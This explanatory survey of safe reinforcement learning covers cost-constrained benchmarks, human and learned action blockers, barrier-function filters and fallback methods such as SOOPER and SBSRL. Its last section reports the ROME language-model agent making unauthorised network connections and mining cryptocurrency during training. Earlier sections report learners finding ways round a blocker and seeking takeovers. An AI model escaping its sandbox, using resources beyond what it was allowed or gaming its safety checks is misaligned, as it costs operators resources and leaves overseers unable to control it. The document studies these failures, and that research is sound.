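Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to measure progress on learning within limits. They describe its tasks as inspired by safety problems in robotics rather than as exact simulations of them. OpenAI hoped that developers would eventually measure AI systems' safety as routinely as their accuracy, and that governments might use such measures in safety standards.

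The benchmark is useful for comparing learning methods because every method faces the same kinds of tasks and the same costs. It gives little evidence of whether a method is safe enough for a real robot. A Point robot that stays exactly at the cost limit throughout training takes 250,000 unsafe steps in 10 million. These steps do no lasting damage in the simulator, because each episode begins with an intact robot and a new layout. A real robot would break long before training ended, and an average of 25 unsafe contacts per episode would be unacceptable if they were with people.

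Very different events can also have the same cost. A step inside a danger zone that has no physical effect has a cost of 1, as does a step in which the robot knocks over a vase. A low total cost therefore doesn't necessarily mean little damage.

The safety score counts only the harms that the designer includes in the cost function. In the easier version of the goal task, hitting the vase incurs no cost, so a policy can break it and still have a perfect safety score. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that cost functions only move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They respond that people could teach a learner the costs through feedback, and that a rule such as not hitting people would carry over between tasks.

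Penalizing some kinds of harm more than others can cause problems. When Li and colleagues penalized collisions more than leaving the road, the simulated car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid other vehicles.

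## Blocking dangerous actions during training

The learners in the Safety Gym tests had to take unsafe actions before they could learn to avoid them. Another strategy is to have a person or a program check each action the learner proposes and replace dangerous ones with safer ones before they take effect. The learner can then explore freely, and safety depends on how reliable the check is.

### Human blocking in Atari games

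In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a human supervisor block a learner's dangerous actions in three Atari video games. They wanted the learner to master each game without a single catastrophe, an action that the supervisor would never accept, even at the start of training. Nothing in a video game is truly catastrophic, so they chose an event to forbid in each one. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avoid all of these by acting differently at the last moment, so the supervisor didn't need to be good at the games.

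Training had three stages:

1. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the game in slow motion. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the learner received a penalty.
2. A neural network, the Blocker, learned from these decisions which actions to block. The researchers set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, even if it also blocked some harmless actions.
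3. The Blocker took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Learners without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the learner caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other learners to enter the forbidden zone, including attempts by one that had earlier earned rewards for entering it.

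In Road Runner, blocking reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not eliminate them. If the learner dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and let the Coyote catch it there. The Blocker failed to prevent this, probably because the position looked unlike anything in its training data, and the death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

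When a learner can gain from a forbidden action, it tries many variations and repeats whichever one the classifier fails to block. The classifier's error rate on past data is therefore a poor guide to its safety.

### The supervisor's hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a person has to spend watching as:

total time = time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

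In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the learner attempted a catastrophe once in 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 examples of these attempts, which comes to about 4.4 hours of supervision. The total is low because a new learner attempts catastrophes often. After 200,000 frames, the learner did so only about once in 100,000 observations. If supervision had begun at that rate, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, the learner might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, and the estimated supervision time was at least a year.

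These estimates are based on the slow learning algorithms of 2017. A faster learner would shorten training, but it would also stop attempting catastrophes sooner, so the Blocker would have fewer examples to learn from. Saunders and colleagues suggest learners that try dangerous actions early, while a person is there to block them, or that call the person only near dangerous or unfamiliar states.

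### Learning from a driver's takeovers

A blocked action tells the learner what not to do. When a driver takes over a car, the driver also demonstrates how to recover, and the period before the takeover shows which driving was acceptable. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, used all of this to train a car one-tenth of full size. The car gave each of 64 short manoeuvres a cost score and chose the lowest. After each takeover, their method sorted the data into three groups:

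- **Good enough:** the steps well before the takeover, whose scores should be below a threshold.
- **Bad:** the last 15 steps before the takeover, whose scores should be above the threshold.
- **Recovery:** the driver's own actions, which should score lower than any alternative.

For example, if the driver takes over after step 50, the first 35 steps count as good enough and the next 15 as bad. The table shows how much data the car needed before it could consistently take a sharp right turn without a collision. Jerkiness measures how abruptly the final policy changed the steering.

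| Method | Samples from the driver | Total samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy full demonstrations | Still collided after 1,680 | Still collided after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Copy only the recoveries | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Use all three groups | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Copying only the recoveries took the least data, but the car weaved from side to side because most of its examples were sharp swerves by a driver already in trouble. Spencer and colleagues proved that such a policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them. In simulation, they found that a moderate level of intervention worked best. Taking over too readily kept the car from encountering varied situations, and rarely taking over gave it too little to learn from.

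The method relies on a consistent driver, and *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) also reports that this family of methods needs one. Human supervisors can be unreliable. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots during training, and the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

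Human corrections can also take up much of the training. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five real tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. They compared HIL-SERL, which relies on an operator for corrections, with three methods that automate most of the help.

| Method | Main source of corrections | Human intervention rate | Success rate |
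|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Human operator | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| AutoSERL | Recovery based on one demonstration | 14.3% | 73.7% |
| UniIntervene | Recovery policy learned beforehand | 18.8% | 83.7% |
| UniIntervene++ | Scheduler that learns during training | 0.8% | 89.7% |

The scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a program written for the task. It receives a small penalty each time it calls for help. Much of the saving in human labour therefore comes from work that people did beforehand, and a person still stands by to take over. Operators step in when the robot is making no progress as well as when it is in danger, so the intervention rate does not measure near-accidents alone.

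### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar situations

A learner could save its supervisor's time by asking for help only when it needs it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this can be safe. As in the model of Liaw and Plaut, the learner sees an input of n numbers in each of T rounds, but instead of abstaining it can ask a mentor to demonstrate an action. Each round has some probability of passing without a catastrophe, and their product is the chance of getting through all T rounds. Regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the learner's.

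Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. They prove that even under this assumption, if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complex, a learner that asks the mentor in an ever smaller share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The right action may change from one small region of inputs to the next, so the learner has to guess wherever it hasn't asked. Each wrong guess may carry little risk, but with 10,000 wrong guesses that each have a one in 1,000 risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than one in 10,000.

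Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one according to the weights. It then looks for the most similar past input for which the mentor chose the action that this policy proposes. If even that input is too different, it asks. It also asks at random in some rounds to correct the weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and for inputs within a limited range, the bounds are:

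regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions to the mentor: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

Over a million rounds with one number per input, the regret bound is 0.01 and the learner asks a question in about 10% of rounds. With ten numbers per input, the bound rises to 0.52 and the learner asks in 72% of rounds. The guarantee is therefore useful only for simple inputs or extremely long runs.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to learners whose actions have lasting effects and that never get a reset. Suppose one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. A learner without help cannot tell them apart, so at best it can abstain. With a mentor, its average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often. Both results compare the learner with the mentor, so neither guarantees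 safety if the mentor is unsafe.

### The smallest safe correction

An engineer who can describe the danger in a formula can use a calculation in place of the supervisor. A *control barrier function* h is a function of the robot's state that is positive where the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows an action only if it satisfies:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

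The number α is positive. Far from the boundary, h may fall quickly, but the permitted rate shrinks as h approaches zero.

Suppose a robot sets its own velocity and h is its distance from a wall in metres. With α = 2, it may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 1 metre away, but only at up to 0.2 metres per second from 0.1 metres away. If it always moves at the highest permitted speed, it halves its distance about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches the wall.

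If the policy proposes a velocity v that breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest one that satisfies it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this as the standard form of such a filter. Let a be the direction in which h rises fastest and let b = −αh. The corrected velocity is:

v_safe = v + ((b − a·v)/|a|²) × a

Suppose the policy proposes (1.5, 0.8) at half a metre from the wall, where the first number is the speed towards the wall and the second is the speed along it. With a = (−1, 0) and b = −1, a·v is −1.5, so the proposal misses the condition by 0.5. The filter corrects it to (1, 0.8), which slows the approach and leaves the motion along the wall unchanged.

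The calculation is only as accurate as the model it uses. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and can slow by only 1 metre per second each second needs 2 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall if it started braking 1 metre away. Here, h has to include the stopping distance. The filter must also act often. The robot in the example is half a metre from the wall, and it would travel 1 metre between corrections if the filter corrected its velocity only once a second.

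### Moving along the boundary

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) represents each limit as a surface and converts each action the policy chooses into a motion that stays within the limit. Near a limit, the robot can move freely along the surface but only slowly towards it. Other parts of the controller cancel any drift towards the limit and bring the robot back if an error takes it across.

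The original version slows motion away from the limit as much as motion towards it. If it cuts speed to a fifth near a wall, a robot trying to back away at 1 metre per second moves at only 0.2 metres per second, so it stays longer where it is least safe. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes the method to slow only actions that bring the robot closer to a limit.

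Tests of the change used simulated air hockey and a simulated quadrotor, mostly with 15 runs per method. The robots learned faster with the new version than with the original and often performed better in the end. Both versions kept violations close to zero, though the new one allowed slightly more at the start because the robot moved more freely. Fast strokes by the simulated arm also caused small violations, because the model did not include the motors' torque or the low-level controller.

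### When the learner relies on the filter

A filter can prevent the learner from discovering which actions are dangerous. Half a metre from the wall, the filter limits speed to 1 metre per second, so a policy that outputs 1.5 metres per second and one that outputs 1 both move at 1 and earn the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favour the safe policy, and the first policy would approach the wall too fast without the filter.

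A learner can even seek intervention. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a driving policy trained with no penalty for human takeovers learned to head straight for the edge of the road, because the human expert would then take control. It succeeded in 2% of test episodes, while a version with the penalty but without another component of the method succeeded in 85%.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, used a similar penalty to train policies that can work without a filter. During simulated training, a barrier function corrects each proposed velocity, and the learner's reward includes this extra term:

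min(a·v − b, 0) + exp(−|v − v_safe|²/σ²) − 1

The first part penalises a proposal for breaking the barrier condition, and the rest penalises its distance from the corrected velocity. In the wall example, with σ = 0.5, a proposal of 1.5 metres per second adds −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13 to the reward. A proposal of 1 metre per second adds nothing, so the two proposals no longer receive the same reward.

Yang and colleagues compared policies on a simple navigation task with 1,000 random obstacle layouts. The table shows how often each policy reached its goal without a collision.

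| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy trained with no protection. The penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter. Adding the filter to the penalty made little difference to the final policy, since the success rates of 92.7% with both and 91.9% with the penalty alone are too close to separate in 1,000 trials. But it sped up learning and prevented safety violations during training. With random disturbances added to the motion, the combined method also succeeded more often without a filter, at 91.7% compared with 87.6% for the penalty alone. Even so, removing the filter from the combined policy raised its failure rate from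 1% to 7.3%.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in simulation and ran them on the real robot without a filter. One barrier function measured the robot's distance from obstacles, and another measured the distance of its swinging foot from the next step. The robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors, including steps 30 centimetres high on which it caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier function. They report these trials in pictures and plots and give no success rate. The trials show that the behaviour can carry over to a real robot, but the barrier function gives no guarantee once the filter is removed.

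Penalizing blocked actions does not always stop a learner from attempting them during training. In Saunders and colleagues' Pong experiment, the learner received a penalty for every blocked action but still attempted a catastrophe in about one episode in 80. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the network and made it always choose its most probable action. They concluded that the network forgot the danger once it stopped encountering it, and they kept the Blocker in place permanently.

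Lin and colleagues test whether the robot depends on automated help by withdrawing that help for short periods. The robot passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The unassisted periods get longer after several passes and shorter after an unsafe deviation. A person can intervene throughout, so the robot can fail the test without causing an accident.

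### What someone must know beforehand

Each of these checks replaces dangerous trials with knowledge that someone has to supply.

| Check | Knowledge required before it can protect the learner |
|---|---|
| Human blocker | How to recognise danger in time, and a safe action to substitute |
| Blocker network | Enough labelled examples of attempted catastrophes |
| Driver who takes over | A consistent standard of acceptable driving |
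| Mentor on request | A safe policy from a known, learnable class, and a measure of similarity between situations |
| Control barrier function | A formula for the safe region, and how each action changes it |
| ATACOM | Formulas for the limits, a model of the robot's motion, and enough freedom of movement to respect all active limits at once |

The formulas are easiest to write for dangers with a clear shape, such as a wall or a joint limit. The robot also has to locate the danger. The G1 used a camera to find obstacles and treated each one as a cylinder, so the calculation would have left out any obstacle the camera missed.

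An extension called D-ATACOM learns the limits from data instead. Its protection is weaker early in training, when its estimate of the limit is still poor. Its original version also begins with a warm-up phase with no limit. On one simulated air hockey task, Magliano and colleagues removed the warm-up, fixed the safety threshold and had the robot learn the limit directly instead of predicting future violations. The robot then learned faster and broke the limit less, mainly because it spent less time exploring without protection.

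## A race car that falls back on a known safe policy

Engineers who can't write the formula that a control barrier function needs may still have a complete policy they trust, such as one trained cautiously in a simulator. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Manuel Wendl, Yarden As and colleagues at ETH Zurich, starts from such a policy to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Its method, SOOPER, is a form of *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which the learner builds a model of how its environment responds and practises mostly inside it.

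OptPess-LP also starts from a safe baseline policy, but it uses one policy for a whole episode. SOOPER begins each episode with the learner's own policy and switches to the baseline partway through if continuing might exceed the risk limit.

### When the baseline takes over

SOOPER's model predicts the car's next state from its current state and action, and estimates the uncertainty σ of that prediction. In practice, the model is an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that each make a prediction, and σ is the spread of those predictions.

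Before each action, SOOPER estimates how much more cost the episode will bring if the learner takes that action and the baseline controls the car from then on:

estimated further cost = expected total of (cost + w × σ) over the remaining steps

The weight w makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a charge wherever the model is unsure. The learner may take the action only if:

cost so far + estimated further cost < limit

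Otherwise the baseline takes over for the rest of the episode. The table shows parts of an invented episode with a limit of 10 and no discounting.

| Step | Cost so far | Estimated further cost | Sum | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | Learner |
| 40 | 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | Learner |
| 80 | 6 | 3.5 | 9.5 | Learner |
| 81 | 6 | 4.2 | 10.2 | Baseline, until the end |

At step 81 the learner proposes a sharp turn near the tyres. The estimate for this turn is 4.2, which takes the sum over the limit, so the baseline takes over and the car doesn't make the turn. Handing over is safe because the estimate of 3.5 at step 80 already included the cost of letting the baseline drive from step 81 onwards, and the expected total at that check was at most 9.5.

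The same turn may become acceptable in a later episode. Suppose 2.4 of the 4.2 is predicted cost and 1.8 is the penalty for uncertainty. If more data halve the penalty, the sum falls to 9.3 and the learner is allowed to make the turn.

### Practising inside the model

Between real episodes, the learner improves its policy in simulated ones. A simulated episode ends when the baseline would take over, and the learner receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the baseline would earn from there.

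Suppose one policy earns 5 before the baseline takes over, and the baseline would earn another 4, for a total of 9. A second policy keeps further from the tyres, never needs the baseline and earns 12, so training favours it. The learner has a single score to maximise, so an ordinary learning algorithm works without a Lagrange multiplier.

Wendl and colleagues tested this design by removing the early endings in two simulated tasks, the race car and a cart that swings up a pole. Costs stayed high because the learner got no signal that it was triggering the baseline. With the early endings, it needed the baseline less and less often. In another test, they kept the fallback rule but trained the policy directly on costs. That version also stayed within the limit, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward.

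The simulated reward also includes an exploration bonus proportional to σ. On the pole task, a medium bonus worked best. With a small one, the learner explored too little, and with a large one, it spent too many episodes gathering information.

### Enlarging the set of safe policies

Besides helping the learner find reward, the bonus serves *expansion*, which means collecting data that show more policies to be safe.

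An optimistic learner without a risk limit doesn't need expansion, because it can try whatever might be best. Under a limit, it can try only policies that the data so far show to be safe, and the best policy may not be among them. Suppose the fastest route to the goal passes close to a tyre at high speed. To show that this route is safe, the learner needs data on how the car steers at high speed, which it could collect in an empty corner of the arena. But driving there earns no reward, so a learner that looks only for reward would never go. SafeOpt deals with the same problem by using some trials to test settings that might enlarge the safe set.

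*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) ignores the reward for a fixed number of episodes and explores by running whichever safe policy would pass through the most uncertain states. It then switches to maximising reward. A policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the limit under every model that fits the data.

Yarden As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs is safe and the final policy is close to the best one it can safely reach. The required number of exploratory episodes grows like T⁶/ε², apart from slower-growing terms, where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the permitted error. For 100 steps and an error of 10, that factor alone is 10 billion.

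In practice, ActSafe needed far fewer. With a Gaussian process as its model, it explored a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart with a pole for ten episodes without breaking the safety limit. A version that relied on the model's average prediction broke the limit but ended with a higher reward.

The Safety Gym tasks with camera images required neural networks, which start untrained, so As and colleagues gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the total, with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. They describe this as data collection under supervision. After the warm-up, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods. In three versions with rare rewards, it also collected much more reward than a learner that pursued reward from the start.

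ActSafe's weakness is that it may collect almost no reward while it explores. SOOPER optimizes for reward and expansion together, so a policy that is both informative and rewarding scores higher than one that is only informative.

### An earlier method with a fixed penalty

SOOPER took the idea of ending an episode at a takeover from SAILR, a method that Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed for a limit on the probability of harm. SAILR compares the risk of the proposed action with the risk of letting a backup policy act now:

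risk after the proposed action − risk under the backup policy > η

If this holds, the backup policy takes over. Suppose the backup has a 2% chance of a crash from the current state, the proposed action would raise that to 5%, and η is 1 percentage point. The increase of 3 points exceeds η, so the backup takes over. If a crash is certain whatever the car does, the difference is zero and the learner keeps control. A rule based on absolute risk would hand control to a backup that couldn't prevent the crash.

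Small permitted increases in risk can add up over an episode. If later steps are discounted by γ, the total extra risk is at most η/(1 − γ). When γ = 0.99 and η is 1 percentage point, this bound is 100%, so it is informative only if η is much smaller.

After a takeover, SAILR's learner receives a reward of −1 and its training episode ends. Wagener and colleagues proved that a learner that solves this altered task well ends up with a policy almost as safe as the backup, even without the backup in place. The price is a possible loss of reward of up to:

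(2/(1 − γ)) × P

Here P is roughly the chance that the backup would interrupt the best policy. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of at most 1 per step, the bound allows a loss of 20 out of a possible 100 if P is 10%, and of all 100 if P is 50%. Better estimates of risk can lower P, but Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR comes with no conditions under which P would fall to zero.

SOOPER replaces the fixed −1 with the baseline's estimated reward, so the learner can distinguish a takeover that loses little reward from one that loses a lot. It also starts the learner's own policy from the baseline. In a test on a Safety Gym task with the goal halved in size, SOOPER started with a policy trained on the larger goal. SAILR started with the same policy but used a simple braking routine as its backup. SAILR stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Two versions that learned their own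 policy from scratch had not succeeded after 200 episodes.

SOOPER's guarantee, unlike SAILR's, covers the learner's policy only when combined with the fallback rule. An engineer who removed the rule after training would lose the guarantee.

### The two theorems and their assumptions

Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER's expected cost is within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that:

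- random disturbances to the car's motion are independent and follow a bell curve
- the motion, the reward and the cost change smoothly, at rates with known upper bounds
- the smoothness norm of the motion has a known upper bound, which is as hard to find here as it is for SafeOpt
- the baseline respects the limit under every model that is plausible before learning starts

The proof also sets the weight on uncertainty. For a state of n numbers, noise of size s, confidence bounds β standard deviations wide and a cost of at most 1 per step, it is:

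w = (γ/(1 − γ)) × (1 + √n) × β/s

The race car's state has seven numbers. With γ = 0.99, β = 2 and s = 0.1, w is about 7,200. For the charges in an episode to total less than 1, the model's uncertainty at each step would have to be about 70,000 times smaller than the noise. A learner that could only measure the same situation repeatedly would need more than five billion measurements to reach that level. In the experiments, the researchers chose w themselves. On the pole task, larger values made the learner keep to the limit more reliably but earn less reward.

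The second theorem states that the regret over N episodes is at most of the order of:

Γ³·⁵ × √N

Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the car's motion, and it grows with N. If Γ is 10, the bound on average regret falls below 1 only after 10 million episodes, ignoring constants.

One of those constants is enormous because the proof relies on the baseline's randomness for data about actions that the fallback rule forbids. A baseline that varies its steering will occasionally take the action the learner would have taken. The constant contains the factor exp(D²/(2v²)), where D is the greatest distance between two actions and v is the standard deviation of the baseline's random variation. The car's steering and throttle each range from −1 to 1, so D² is 8. If v is 0.2, the factor is about 10⁴³. The theorem therefore shows that SOOPER eventually finds the best policy, but it gives no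 useful bound on how long that takes.

This theorem needs two further assumptions. The best policy must stay strictly below the limit, though it may come arbitrarily close. From every state, the baseline must cause no more expected cost than the best policy would. If this second assumption fails, SOOPER finds only the best of the policies from which the baseline can always take over safely.

### Tests in simulation

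The first experiments imitated the move from a simulator to the real world. The researchers trained a baseline in one version of a task, then let the learner continue in another version with different dynamics. In the race car task, the training version left out the interaction between tyres and ground. The researchers compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for CMDPs on five tasks, with five runs each. SOOPER stayed within the limit in all five tasks, and in each it earned at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit.

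Two further tests changed the source of the baseline or the type of input:

- **Stored data.** The researchers trained a cautious baseline on 2 million stored transitions from a Safety Gym task. SOOPER then earned more than the other methods and stayed within the limit.
- **Camera images.** On the pole task, the learner saw only three successive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. It stayed within the limit and came close to the best possible reward. It had help from an image-processing network already trained on a slightly different version of the task.

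SOOPER also stayed within the limit when random errors of up to 0.25 disturbed its actions, which range from −1 to 1, even though such errors break the proof's assumption about noise.

The two million stored transitions correspond to 2,000 Safety Gym episodes, and the reported costs don't include any harm done while collecting them.

The reported costs are generally averages over 128 episodes, which suits a limit on expected cost but can hide a bad episode. They are also undiscounted totals, whereas the theorem limits discounted cost, in which later steps count less. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start, so a policy can satisfy the theorem's limit even if its total cost exceeds that limit.

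### The real car

The real car took a new action 60 times a second, and its controls and the cameras tracking it both responded with a delay. Its baseline came from a simulator based on the equations of motion. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward, and Wendl and colleagues report that it stayed within the limit throughout.

They also trained a baseline from 25,000 real transitions, roughly ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit. The experiment shows that SOOPER can start from a small dataset, but the policy from the simulator collected that data, so SOOPER still depended on an existing cautious policy.

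These results are good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Even if none of the five runs breached the limit, that would rule out only a breach rate above about 45% per run, at 95% confidence. The published curves also show the average over the five runs, so one run could have exceeded the limit without the average doing so.

The car could touch a tyre and still stay within the limit. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch counted for little and a fast crash for a lot. A limit on expected cost also permits a serious crash if it is unlikely enough. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

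The guarantee also depends on a baseline that is safe from the start. The researchers tried three baselines that differed in caution, and SOOPER reached the best performance from each. But all three respected the limit, so the test doesn't show what happens if the simulator is badly wrong. In that case, SOOPER could fall back on a policy that crashes the car.

The proof also requires confidence bounds that contain the car's true motion, which the ensemble of neural networks used on the car doesn't guarantee. If all the networks make the same mistake about a patch of slippery floor, their predictions agree, so σ is small and SOOPER adds almost no penalty for uncertainty.

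Each episode begins from a new starting position, so damage or a bad position is not supposed to carry over from the last one. Someone can put a small car back in place, but a rover on Mars has to recover by itself. The researchers list learning without resets as an open problem.

### Checking several possible models

In May 2026, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, including Wendl and As) proposed a different way to handle uncertainty. The method, SBSRL, samples several possible models of the car's motion and requires the policy to respect the limit, minus a safety margin, under every one. Suppose the limit is 10, the margin is 1 and five models predict costs of 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9.5. The average is 7.5, but the learner must reject the policy because 9.5 is above 9. SBSRL needs no weight w and no baseline to take over during an episode, but it still needs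 a policy known to be safe at the start.

SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a minimum threshold for a policy's total uncertainty. The learner runs the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies that reach this threshold. If the threshold is 2, the learner chooses a policy with a reward of 11 and an uncertainty of 3 over one with a reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 1. If the second policy had an uncertainty of 2.5, the learner would choose it and give up no predicted reward to explore. Exploration ends when no safe policy reaches the threshold. The engineer still has to choose the threshold, because the value in the proof is hard to calculate.

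With a Gaussian process as the model, Vignola and colleagues proved that SBSRL is safe in every episode with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The proof needs enough sampled models for at least one to lie close to the truth. For a state of n numbers, a smoothness norm of at most B and a failure probability of δ, that takes at least about:

ln(1/δ) × exp(nB²/2)

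For seven numbers, a norm of 2 and a failure probability of 5%, the proof requires 3.6 million models. The researchers used 30 in their Gaussian process experiments and five neural networks on the real car. They say that far fewer samples are enough in practice, and that the guarantee does not cover the neural-network version.

In simulation, SBSRL learned to swing up a pendulum in fewer episodes than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes only exploring. On five larger tasks, with 25 runs per task, SBSRL stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods that did so. The comparison included SOOPER.

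The team then repeated the race car experiment, starting from 25,000 real transitions. SBSRL earned more reward than its starting policy and kept the average cost within a limit of 15, which allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training, which supports the decision to check each model separately. The experiment had three runs of 75 episodes. Even if the policy had stayed fixed, 225 episodes without a breach would show only that the breach rate is below about 1.3%.

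## Unauthorised actions by the ROME language-model agent during training

During training, ROME, a language-model agent, made unauthorised network connections and used the hardware of the team training it to mine cryptocurrency, although neither was part of any task. The team relied on a *sandbox*, a closed-off computer environment meant to contain the agent's actions. SOOPER's race car had a cautious policy to fall back on and a cost for hitting the tyres, but the team describes no equivalent of either for ROME.

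The account comes from ROME's developers, an Alibaba-affiliated team. Weixun Wang, XiaoXiao Xu and colleagues (2025) devote about a page to it in *Let It Flow*, a long technical paper. The paper appeared in December and the team revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The story reached the general news in March 2026 with Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, which reported that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to requests for comment.

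### How the agent collects its own data

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It becomes an agent when a computer carries out the commands in that text. ROME's training by reinforcement learning repeats these steps:

1. The agent reads a task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and writes some reasoning and a command.
2. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which the agent reads before it writes the next command.
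3. When the attempt ends, a separate program tests the result and assigns a reward.
4. Training adjusts the network to make the text of successful attempts more likely, and the updated agent makes new attempts.

Each attempt is an episode. The state is everything the agent has read and written so far, and an action is the next stretch of text up to a command. The agent explores because it draws each token at random, according to the probabilities the model gives every possible next token, so two attempts at the same task may differ from the first command onwards.

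An agent rarely solves a long task through random variation. The ROME team therefore starts some attempts partway through a successful one, so the agent has fewer decisions to get right. The team can move the starting point back as the agent improves. On one hard task, ordinary sampling produced only failures during training, but the agent learned to solve the task from the beginning by training on attempts that started partway through.

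A successful attempt reinforces all of its commands, including any that did nothing useful. The team gives later commands more weight:

weight of a command = γᵏ × final reward

Here k is the number of commands after this one. If γ is 0.9 and there are ten commands, the last has a weight of 1 and the first has a weight of 0.39.

### How the team traced the alerts to the agent

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach internal systems, and others were traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs.

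The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred during particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the team could see in the logs that the agent had started the commands that led to the traffic. In the most striking case, the agent opened a connection through which an outside computer could have reached the server. The mining took computing power away from training and raised its cost.

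The logs are stronger evidence than the timing. The team's system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once, so some agent is executing code at almost any moment, and a match in time alone would prove little. However, the team does not publish the logs from these episodes or say how many episodes there were. Without the logs, an outsider can't check whether the agent wrote a mining program, downloaded one deliberately or installed a software package that contained one.

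In response, the team classified the problems in its logs as harmful actions, disregard of instructions and limits, or behaviour that people can't trust or audit. It then built training tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job that nudges the agent towards changing protected system files, and added example solutions that avoid the hazards. Axios reports that the researchers also tightened the restrictions on the model. The paper's evaluations measure how well ROME performs tasks but not how often it still breaks rules, so they don't show whether these changes worked.

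### A limit that the reward left out

The ROME team gives a positive reward only when an attempt passes all of its tests. The reward doesn't otherwise depend on what the agent did along the way, and the paper describes no penalty for crossing the sandbox's boundary. A filter discards attempts spoiled by faulty services or repeated invalid commands, but the agent doesn't learn from discarded attempts, so discarding them can't train it to avoid anything. The software around the agent can also intercept destructive commands, though the team doesn't say whether this check was active during training.

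In CMDP terms, the agent maximised the return J(π) with no cost term C(π). The sandbox was supposed to make a cost term unnecessary by making harm impossible at every step. This approach has an advantage for language-model agents, because nobody can list in advance all the harmful things that a program with a command line might do.

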